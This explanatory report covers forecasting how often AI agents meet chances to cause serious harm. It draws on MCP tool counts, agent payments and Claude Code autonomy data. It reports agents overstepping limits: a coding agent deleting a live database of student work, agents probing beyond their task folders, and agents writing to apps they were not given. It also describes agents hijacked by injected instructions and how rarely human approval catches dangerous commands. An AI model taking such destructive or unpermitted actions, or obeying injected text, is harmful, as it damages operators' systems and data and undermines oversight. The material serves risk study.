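# Forecasting how often AI agents meet chances to do serious harm as their permissions and tasks grow

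## Opportunity, propensity and why incidents can rise when behaviour does not change

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves any action to the person reading its reply, an agent acts directly on a company's computers, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result. Companies now use agents to answer customers, make payments, handle data and release software.

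Published definitions of an AI agent differ mainly over human supervision. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, require only that a language model reason about tasks and use external tools to act toward goals. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also require that a human exercise little or no oversight. Jiang and Colditz's wider definition is more useful for estimating harm, because an agent whose operator approves every step can still wipe a disk once the operator has stopped reading the requests.

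In one case from *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents that users reported on X, the coding agent Claude Code ran a command that deleted an entire live infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of student work. Forecasting how often such incidents will happen requires estimating how many chances agents get to do damage and how often they take them. The number of chances can grow quickly, so incidents can rise even if agents behave exactly as before.

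### A database within reach

Suppose a small online shop has an agent write its weekly sales report using a copy of the order database. One week the agent issues a command that empties every table, and the shop loses an hour restoring the copy. Now suppose a developer has left the password to the live database in a settings file in the same folder. The model, its instructions and its tendency to issue destructive commands are unchanged, but the same command sent with that password deletes the customers' orders.

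The developer has changed the agent's *permission*, which means everything the agent is technically able to read, change or execute, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. This includes what it can do with any credentials (passwords, access keys) it can reach. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) similarly count dormant permissions and unused tool access towards an agent's reach, because an attack can activate them.

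An *opportunity* is a step at which an agent could carry out a seriously harmful action with the tools and access it then has. An agent working on the copy of the database has none. If the live password is in the folder, nearly every step may be an opportunity, so counting them requires a rule, such as one for each time the agent connects to the live database. A finer rule gives more opportunities and a lower chance of harm at each. The product of the two stays the same, but opportunity counts based on different rules are not comparable.

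*Exposure* is the number of opportunities that arise in a stated period. *Propensity* is the probability that the agent takes the harmful action, given an opportunity. Propensity is separate from capability, and *PropensityBench* (2025) isolates it by giving the model a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which can finish the task, so that its choice reflects inclination rather than skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by researchers from several countries, states that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing propensity, and that the science of doing so is at an early stage.

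Finally, an *incident* is an event, small or disastrous, in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or went beyond what its operator allowed. The calculations below cover only serious incidents, because only those require an opportunity as defined above. In the experiments of *The Missing Boundary* (2026), for example, agents never lost control in any condition that lacked an unsafe action they could execute.

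### The basic identity

Call one assignment, from start to stop, a run. Then

expected incidents = runs × opportunities per run × propensity.

The first two factors multiply to give the exposure. In an invented example, a company starts 10,000 runs a month, opportunities arise at a rate of 2 per 100 runs, and the agent's propensity is 1 in 1,000. The exposure is 200 opportunities a month, and the expected number of incidents is 0.2 a month, or about one every five months. The chance of at least one incident in a given month is 18%.

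The 18% takes one further step. The chance that an opportunity passes without harm is 0.999. If the 200 opportunities are independent, the chance that all of them pass without harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 0.819, which leaves 0.181 for at least one incident. When opportunities are many and propensity is small, that long product almost equals e<sup>−0.2</sup>, where 0.2 is the expected number of incidents. The number of incidents then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events, and

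chance of at least one incident = 1 − e<sup>−(expected incidents)</sup>.

Suppose the company then doubles its runs and triples the opportunities per run by connecting the agent to more systems.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Opportunities per 100 runs | 2 | 6 |
| Exposure (opportunities per month) | 200 | 1,200 |
| Propensity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
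| Expected incidents per month | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 18% | 70% |

The agent has not changed, although a manager who went from a quiet half-year to an incident most months would probably suspect the latest version of the model. The expected number of incidents grew sixfold, while the chance of at least one grew not quite fourfold, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The expected number is therefore the better quantity to follow in a forecast.

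The weak point of the Poisson step is its assumption that incidents are independent. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which applies the same formula to break-ins on computer networks, gives the example of hundreds of machines behind one vulnerable gateway, where the expected number of events stays the same but they arrive in bunches. Suppose that incidents in the invented company always came four at a time because four agents share a password. The company would still expect 1.2 incidents a month, but from an average of 0.3 bunches. The chance of a month with any incident would drop from 70% to 26%, and the chance of a month with four or more would rise from 3% to 26%.

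Some researchers also multiply by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calculates expected harm as a model's failure rate on a benchmark, times a term for prevalence in real use, times the severity of each harm. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts or dollars within its scope. The numbers in both works are only illustrative, and a forecaster who counts incidents above a stated level of seriousness can put off estimating how much harm each one does. Multiplying averages also misleads when risky agents and risky settings tend to occur together. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, where an attack worsened all three factors at once, the true expected loss was 2.12 times the product of the separate averages.

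### Telling the factors apart in data

A failure rate over all runs combines opportunity with propensity. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers separated the two by planting hazards in the agents' surroundings and recording whether each agent read them. One hazard was an injected instruction, which is text that tries to hijack the agent. Agents read it in 53% of nearly 34,000 runs. They failed in 20% of the runs where they read it and in 0.2% of the runs where they did not.

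Separating opportunity from propensity changes how two models compare. On a hazard that tempted agents to write to an app they had not been given, DeepSeek V3.2 failed in 18% of all runs and Qwen3 235B in 14%. Among runs where the agent read the cue, the rates were 30% and 28%. Most of the gap arose because DeepSeek reached the cue in 53% of its runs and Qwen in only 35%.

So the number of opportunities per run depends partly on whether the agent wanders beyond what its task requires. Jiang and Colditz, who are public-health researchers, studied wandering the way epidemiologists study smoking, by following 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 sandboxed tasks. Agents that had opened files they did not need had about twice the odds of going on to probe outside their task folder (odds ratio 1.96, 95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). The interval is wide, and because the study was observational,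 the wandering may not cause the probing.

Their other result bears more directly on the identity. Agents probed in 18% of the 3,600 tasks, and that share hardly changed between early and late tasks, even as the agents opened fewer unneeded files. At a steady rate per task, an operator who assigns twice as many tasks should expect twice as many probes. Probing in a sandbox is far from serious harm, but incidents of serious harm would also rise in proportion to the number of tasks if their rate per task stayed steady.

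### Where the extra exposure comes from

Exposure can grow through tools, task length, credentials and the number of agents, and each enters the identity at a different place.

An agent with more tools can take more kinds of step that do damage, especially when they are action tools, which change something outside the model instead of only reading or analysing. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the related case of an agent that accumulates skills. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one skill causes a violation is one minus the product of the chances that each does not. At an invented 1% risk per skill, 50 skills give about a 40% chance of a violation and 200 skills about 87%. The paper rescales this figure by how often the agent uses each skill, to keep it from approaching 100%. That is sensible for comparing agents, but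 it removes the growth in risk that a forecast of incidents needs to capture.

A longer task contains more steps and gives an agent that meets an obstacle more time to try ways around it, so the calculation has to cover successive attempts. Credentials turn harmless steps into opportunities without any change to the tool list or the task, as the password did in the shop. More agents mean more runs, and if the agents share passwords or exchange messages, they also break the independence that the Poisson step relies on.

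Because the factors multiply, a 50% rise from each of the four sources would increase expected incidents about fivefold if the sources did not overlap. They probably do overlap (a new tool often comes with its own credential), so a multi-factor forecast has to account for that.

### Why a count needs a denominator

If the number of incidents doubles, agents may have become more likely to do harm when they have the chance, or they may have had twice as many chances. We can't tell which from the incident count alone.

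Regulators of automated cars met this problem earlier. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine the crash reports that US companies must file and point out that a system which drives more miles, or in harder conditions, has more opportunities to produce a reportable crash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, acknowledges in the data notes to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies need not submit the number of vehicles they operate or the distances these travel, and that it has not adjusted the crash counts for any measure of exposure.

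*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) illustrates the difference between crash counts and crash rates. Using reports for 2021 to 2024, it counts 89 Waymo crashes, 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had the most crashes, but over about 50 million miles its driverless cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same places. Cruise and Zoox don't disclose their driverless mileage, so nobody outside the companies can calculate their crash rates.

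Crashes per mile are an imperfect comparison too, because a mile is only a rough measure of how many dangerous situations a car meets, much as a run is for an agent. Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin, where the sample was small. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for matching conditions as well as a denominator. Their position paper has no new data and leaves open how far the scheme applies to other systems, though it names autonomous agents as candidates. Agent incident counts need a denominator regardless, because that requirement follows from arithmetic.

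Most counts of agent incidents lack a measure of exposure, such as how much agents were used. *Scheming in the wild* found 65 incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts complaining about AI in general grew only 1.3-fold, so greater public discontent does not fully explain the rise. The paper gives three other possible explanations: a change in propensity, wider use of agents, and more attention to well-documented cases. Agents whose behaviour had not changed would produce the same rise if their exposure grew 4.9-fold. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, cautions that none of its counts estimates incidence, prevalence or any vendor's risk, partly because people seldom report cases where controls worked.

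Trout and colleagues tried to estimate AI incidents per unit of use. They combined news reports, lawsuits and company disclosures into an index of incidents, which grew about 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while their index of usage grew about 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, and they still found a fall in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two data sources. They call the result directional. It rests on three yearly data points, mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented, and may reflect growing underreporting. There was almost no fall when both counts came from the same company. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold in a year, while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold.

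The usage index also does not count agents' opportunities to do harm. It consists of users, messages, tokens and spending, mostly from consumers, and a message to an agent that holds a live credential is not equivalent to a message to a chatbot. Even if we take the improvement per use at face value, the incident index still nearly quadrupled.

A proper denominator would come from logs of what each agent could reach at each step. Usually only operators hold these logs, and as Lin and colleagues note of deployed systems generally, they also have an interest in the result. If an operator did not record access from the start, the exposure may be impossible to reconstruct later.

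## Tool access: 177,000 public agent tools, 2024 to 2026

Operators keep their logs private, but developers publish many of the tools that agents use, so anyone can count these tools. The largest counts cover tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to other software.

A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, writes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it needs. Once a user connects the server to an agent, the agent's model reads these details, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The server carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Any agent that supports MCP can use the same server.

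*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines what agents were becoming able to do by classifying 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches risks from AI, and the study is part of a joint project with the Bank of England.

### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After dropping duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard entries that were not MCP servers. That left 19,388 servers whose documentation described their tools.

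The same model then sorted the tools by effect. Perception tools read data, for example by searching the internet or querying a database. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, as a calculator or a simulation does. Action tools make changes, for example by editing files, running code, sending emails or clicking buttons in a browser. A perception tool can still contribute to harm, because it may expose the agent to an injected instruction on a web page or a password in a file. However, an agent that can only read cannot use either.

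The model also classified each server as narrow-purpose if it gives the agent access to something limited, such as one company's cryptocurrency service, or general-purpose if it gives access to an open-ended environment, such as a web browser or a computer's whole file system. Stein applied each server's label to all of its tools.

Human reviewers with machine learning degrees labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels and 72% of the general versus narrow purpose labels, though much of the agreement on purpose could have come from chance. The trend in action tools is therefore better supported than the trend in general-purpose tools.

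To score each tool's stakes, Stein had the model match it to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. Stein gave each tool its occupation's score on this measure, from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 75 as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium.

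The score rates an occupation, so it is a poor guide to what a single tool can do. Stein notes that tools for medical occupations may process images but do not authorise prescriptions, so their scores overstate the danger. Scores that understate the danger are more worrying for a forecast of serious incidents. Computer systems administration counts as medium stakes, yet an agent with administrator's tools can wipe a live database, as Claude Code did to the students' work.

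### What developers published and what they installed

Stein estimated use from downloads on NPM and PyPI, the registries developers use to install JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had download records. Over the whole sixteen months, the mix of tools developers downloaded was very different from the mix they published.

| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
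|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14% | 45% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because developers installed servers that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. The 27% starting figure is uncertain because few people downloaded any MCP server in the protocol's first months. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the same study, gives 24% instead.

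General-purpose servers grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were of servers with tools that can take actions. This matters because an agent with a browser can read hostile instructions on a web page and then carry them out through the same server.

A few popular servers largely determine these shares. The top 13 account for 79% of NPM downloads, and another 13 account for 43% of PyPI downloads. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few of them could affect the results.

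Software development and other IT work made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance, business management and customer service came next, with 18% of tools but only about 5% of downloads. Developers are probably overrepresented in the download data because they are the people who install packages from NPM and PyPI. On Smithery, which also counts uses of servers that run remotely, IT tools made up about 80% of use. The download trends mostly describe coding agents, so they may not apply to an agent that handles insurance claims.

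Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations. Stein singles out finance as an exception, because high-stakes financial occupations had more action tools than a curve fitted across occupations predicted. But that curve explains only about 3% of the differences between occupations, so a departure from it means little. The growth in payment tools is better evidence that agents are moving into high-stakes work.

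Agents are also helping to build the tools. In January 2025, 6% of newly created servers showed signs of AI assistance within their first month, and by February 2026, 62% did. Stein looked for traces such as configuration files for coding agents and the signatures these agents add to their changes. Text that a developer pastes in from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so the true share is probably higher at both dates. Some of the rise may come from developers switching from chatbots to agents that sign their work.

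If agents make new servers easy to write, the number of published tools can rise even if no one uses the new ones. Agents may also start writing their own tools as needed, without publishing them. Stein expects the method to stop being useful at that point.

### From installations to expected incidents

Installing a server widens an agent's permission, but a forecast needs the number of opportunities, which installations do not reveal.

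Download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool. The registries record installations, and an installation might be a developer trying a server once or a company setting up a fresh virtual machine for every run. A company that installs a server once and uses it ten thousand times adds one download. Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a browser server only to take screenshots also adds to the count for clicking and typing.

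Growth in total downloads is even harder to use in a forecast than the shares. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a factor of 175. Multiplying the runs of the hypothetical company in the earlier example by 175 would raise its expected incidents from 0.2 to 35 a month, although its actual runs had only doubled. The increase in downloads reflects a new standard spreading among developers, many of whom may already have connected their agents to the same systems in some other way.

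The average growth rate would mislead even a forecaster who only wanted to predict downloads. Had downloads grown at a constant monthly rate between those two figures, they would have totaled about 43 million. Stein's total is 78 million, so downloads climbed steeply at first and more slowly later.

The rise in the share of action tools is more useful, because the share cannot exceed 100%. If an agent's calls had followed the same mix as downloads, with the same number of calls per run, its action calls would have risen 2.4-fold between November 2024 and February 2026. From 65%, the share can grow by at most another factor of 1.5. It may already have levelled off, since the share over all sixteen months, which is weighted towards the later months, is almost the same as the share in the last month.

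A forecaster could therefore multiply opportunities per run by a factor between 1 and 1.5 to allow for a further shift towards action tools. This assumes that the fraction of action calls that could do serious harm stays the same, which the download data can't confirm. Most file edits, for example, are harmless and easy to undo. Estimating how many actions are irreversible requires records of what agents did, such as those Anthropic has analysed for its own API. The download data barely constrain forecasts for general-purpose tools. Stein's fitted curve levels off at 55% of downloads, with a 95% interval from 50% to 100%.

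Counting public tools also misses those that companies build for internal use. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The missing tools are probably more dangerous than the public ones, since companies have little reason to publish tools that, for example, change their payroll.

Public tools are most useful as an early sign of which permissions agents will get next. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did the same. One example does not establish a typical lead time, but an operator planning a year ahead could watch for new kinds of server in its field.

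### Larger counts from late 2026

In October 2026, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reported 1,328,233 tools from 124,267 servers. That is 7.5 times Stein's total, but the difference does not measure growth, because Tang and colleagues searched 17 marketplaces, kept projects without stars, and extracted tools from source code instead of documentation.

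The software share depends heavily on the categories used. Tang and colleagues class only 15% of their tools as software development, compared with Stein's 67%. Stein's category covers the design and maintenance of all IT systems, whereas Tang and colleagues put infrastructure, data and the web in separate categories. A forecast that gave software agents a lower risk than other agents would change a great deal depending on which scheme it used.

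Tang and colleagues sorted about 953,000 tools by what they do into 58,915 capabilities, or roughly 16 tools for each. For example, 18 different tools send an email through Gmail. An agent that already has one of them can't take any new kind of action with the other 17, so a count of distinct capabilities is more useful to the agent's operator than a count of tools.

Many published servers don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135, and only 195 of them could be run. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 59% lacked the optional safety annotations, labels that can, for example, mark a tool as read-only. An operator who wants to count an agent's action tools will often have to inspect each tool.

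Other servers work but are closed to outsiders. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues contacted 332,130 remote addresses for *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of advertising. Of these, 101,363 let them in and listed what they offered, while another 159,724 required credentials. Servers behind a login are more likely to reach somebody's private account, so the open servers are probably a poor sample of where serious harm could happen.

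Pouryousef and colleagues wanted to call tools without causing damage, and only 39% of the 1.18 million they found passed their test for being read-only and safe. The remaining 61% are not all action tools, because the test also excluded tools that touched private data, cost money, or gave no sign of whether they were read-only.

### Payments as a check on tool counts

Payments leave records, so they offer a rare chance to compare the number of tools with what agents do. Stein counted 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The paper's text describes these servers as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption describes them as having any payment tools, which could include servers that only display invoices.

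The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold in that time, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in all public tools. The concern is that many of the new payment tools move cryptocurrency, where transfers are hard to reverse and no bank will refund them.

Payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars, appear on a public blockchain. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million of these payments on Base, the main blockchain they studied, in the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

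Most of the payments are not evidence that the services had customers. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and in another 64% it moved between linked wallets, which usually shared a source of funds. The researchers could trace only about $188,000 to a service they could name, and they estimated that independent spending was at most $20.3 million. Inflating the count costs operators almost nothing because the companies that relay the payments cover the transaction fees. It is also impossible to tell from the records whether an agent or an ordinary script made a payment.

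Even when these payments are real, they add few opportunities for serious harm. More than 87% of x402 payments on Base were worth ten cents or less, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, a German report of figures from the analysis company Chainalysis. An agent would have to repeat such a payment thousands of times to do serious harm. Counting each one as an opportunity would make the exposure estimate far too high and the propensity calculated from it far too low.

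Ordinary shopping through agents is growing fast from a very small base. Daily spending through Stripe's wallet for agents rose nearly 80-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, according to the company's chief economist (Inc. Russia, 2026). Spending doubled in the last month of that period, so it had already risen nearly 40-fold by mid-October. Stripe did not disclose the amounts. At Uber, agents placed about 500 of some 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October.

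Other payment companies report something similar. Mastercard's managers told investors that agent transactions were rising every week but were not yet significant (The Paypers, *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, 2026). In India, agent traffic at the payment company Cashfree's checkout has grown 16-fold since the financial year began (Kawale, *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put AI at the core*, 2026), though this traffic includes agents that buy nothing.

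Account limits matter more than any of these growth rates for a company that lets an agent make payments. Cashfree's new wallet lets users set a budget and rules for the agent's spending, and the agent never receives their card or bank details. If the budget is small, the agent may make hundreds of payments without ever having a chance to do serious harm.

Banks are also setting limits. Inc. Russia reports that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials, which removes opportunities for harm wherever the bank can enforce it. Wells Fargo has instead made customers responsible, from 24 November, for what their authorised agents do. That changes who pays for a mistaken transfer, but the agent can still make one.

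## Autonomy granted by users: Claude Code and the Anthropic API

A budget caps what an agent can spend, but its user decides how many steps it takes before anyone looks at the result. Users can refuse a bad command if they approve each one, but they lose that check when they switch approval off, even though the agent has no new tools.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Miles McCain and colleagues analysed records from Claude Code and the Anthropic API from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow a session from start to finish. The API lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. It serves thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests come from the same agent, so the researchers examined the API traffic one tool call at a time.

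### The median turn and the longest turns

The researchers timed Claude Code's turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

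Extending the median trend by a year gives a forecast of no change, while extending the 99.9th percentile trend, at about 1.8 times per quarter, gives a roughly tenfold increase, to turns of nearly eight hours. The second forecast was already going wrong when the study came out, because the longest turns had shortened somewhat since mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions. It also suggests that people back from holiday swapped hobby projects for narrower work tasks. Both explanations are guesses, but if either is right, the 99.9th percentile can rise or fall without any one user changing their habits.

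Estimating incidents requires the total number of opportunities, which neither percentile measures. Suppose 1,000 turns consist of 990 short ones averaging a minute and a half and ten long ones averaging 15 minutes, or 1,635 minutes in all. If the long turns become 1.8 times as long, the total rises to 1,755 minutes. Exposure per turn then grows by 7% if opportunities are spread evenly over working time, or by 80% if they arise only in the long turns, perhaps because only those reach live systems. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to tell which is closer. Either way, a doubling of users in about six weeks would add more exposure than the longer turns did, provided the new users were about as active as the old ones.

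The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers infer that users were giving Claude more ambitious work as they came to trust it, and that models can handle more autonomy than people grant them. For comparison, they cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. If the researchers are right, turns could get much longer without any new model.

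Data from outside Anthropic are less clear on this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from companies, puts the median turn at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. The spike might come from a few eager early users. The levels are not comparable with Anthropic's because Jellyfish includes idle time, which lengthens a turn without adding opportunities for harm. One agent in its data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

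Actions are a better unit than minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100, so a session had roughly 40 actions. A prompt from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task set off about five actions, and one from an expert set off about twelve.

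Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. An agent that deploys software is more likely to touch a live system than one that fixes a bug in a local copy. If all opportunities for serious harm came from operating sessions, the average number of opportunities per session would have risen by half, and a chart of turn lengths would not show the increase.

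OpenAI's data on Codex, its agent for coding and office work, also show that use grew fastest for the largest tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users who had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. By May that share had reached 25.6%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), and 80.6% had made a request for more than half an hour of work. OpenAI used a model to estimate these times and calls the estimates directional.

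However, the share of users who did something at least once can rise just because users send more requests. Someone who sends twice as many requests is more likely to include a very long one, even if the typical request stays the same.

Turn length also doesn't account for agents running in parallel. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's staff, the heaviest 1% of users generate over 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock. These staff have no usage limits and know the models unusually well, so their usage is a poor guide to an ordinary company's current exposure.

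### What approval catches

At the time of the February study, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the increase as gradually growing trust, but notes that some users may just be adjusting the default to suit themselves.

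Another possible reason is that heavy users were more willing to switch approval off from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

The curve also plots automatic approval against users' experience, not calendar time, so a forecaster can't extend it by a year without estimating how experienced users will be by then. A product that is doubling its users has many beginners, who lower the average rate of automatic approval. When growth slows, the average user becomes more experienced, and automatic approval becomes more common even if every user follows the same curve as before.

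When people approve actions by hand, the calculation of expected incidents must also include the chance that they let a harmful action through. The effect of more automatic approval depends on that chance. If people caught every dangerous command, only sessions on automatic approval would be at risk, and a rise in their share from 20% to 40% would double the expected incidents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high rate does not prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

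The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If users catch 13.6% of the harmful actions they review, a harmful action gets through 89% of the time when a fifth of sessions run on automatic approval, and 92% of the time when two fifths do. That increase in automatic approval raises expected incidents by 3%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer working on a live database may catch more. If developers catch half of the harmful actions they review, the same increase in automatic approval raises expected incidents by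 17%.

The decline over the session also means the factor is not constant. Longer sessions would add actions and weaken the review of each one, so a forecast that counted only the extra actions would be too low. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the pattern fits earlier research on security warnings, which people heed less as they see more of them. It adds that little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy approve the remaining actions more carefully.

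Many sessions that count as manually approved prompt the user for approval less often than the label implies. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 43% had a rule covering a program such as Python, which in effect lets the agent run anything, because it can write its own script. Another 5% allowed every shell command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizable minority of OpenAI staff with the same kind of rule for Python. The share of Claude Code users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate everyone would have one within a year, so the growth has to slow.

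### Whether users and Claude still intervene

Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that they have shifted from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It adds that harder tasks may simply need more input.

This is good evidence that experienced users pay attention, but weaker evidence that they prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A correction might prevent a destructive command, but none of the listed reasons is specifically about danger.

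The interruption rate per turn doesn't account for changes in the number of actions per turn. Expert prompts set off more than twice as many actions as novice prompts, while the interruption rate did not quite double. If expertise at the task rises with experience using Claude Code, users would interrupt slightly less often per action as they gained experience. This comparison is rough because experience and expertise are different measures, but it suggests that the rise to 9% should not count as a near doubling of supervision.

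Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions from open-source developers, Claude Code asked less often than users interrupted. It asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of them. The researchers were surprised that Claude's clarification rate was so far below the one Anthropic reported. Users objected to or corrected the result after about 46% of prompts, which is a lot of supervision, though it comes after the agent has acted.

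A forecast should account for which steps Claude stops before, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In its breakdown, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice of approaches, 11% asked for approval or confirmation before an action, and 12% asked for missing credentials or access. A user who responds to a request for credentials by pasting in a password expands the agent's permissions, so that kind of stop can increase exposure.

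### How Claude rated a million tool calls

For the API, the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means that nothing happens if the action goes wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions. The researchers set no fixed criteria for the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgment, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for measuring how dangerous any one action is.

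Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, though Anthropic cannot tell simulated trades from real ones. Planting hidden code that steals access keys had the highest risk among the published examples, at 6.0, but Anthropic believes that many of these calls came from security tests.

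Group averages are better for describing typical use than for forecasting rare disasters, because one catastrophic deployment among thousands of routine ones barely changes the mean. Anthropic's privacy rules also remove any group with too few calls or customers, and an unusual and dangerous use would be in such a group.

Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no person involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound.

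The share of calls with a person involved fell from 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The unattended share therefore rose from 13% to 33%. An operator whose agents moved entirely from the simplest tasks to complex ones would have about 2.5 times as many unattended calls for the same total. The increase would be smaller for a mixed workload.

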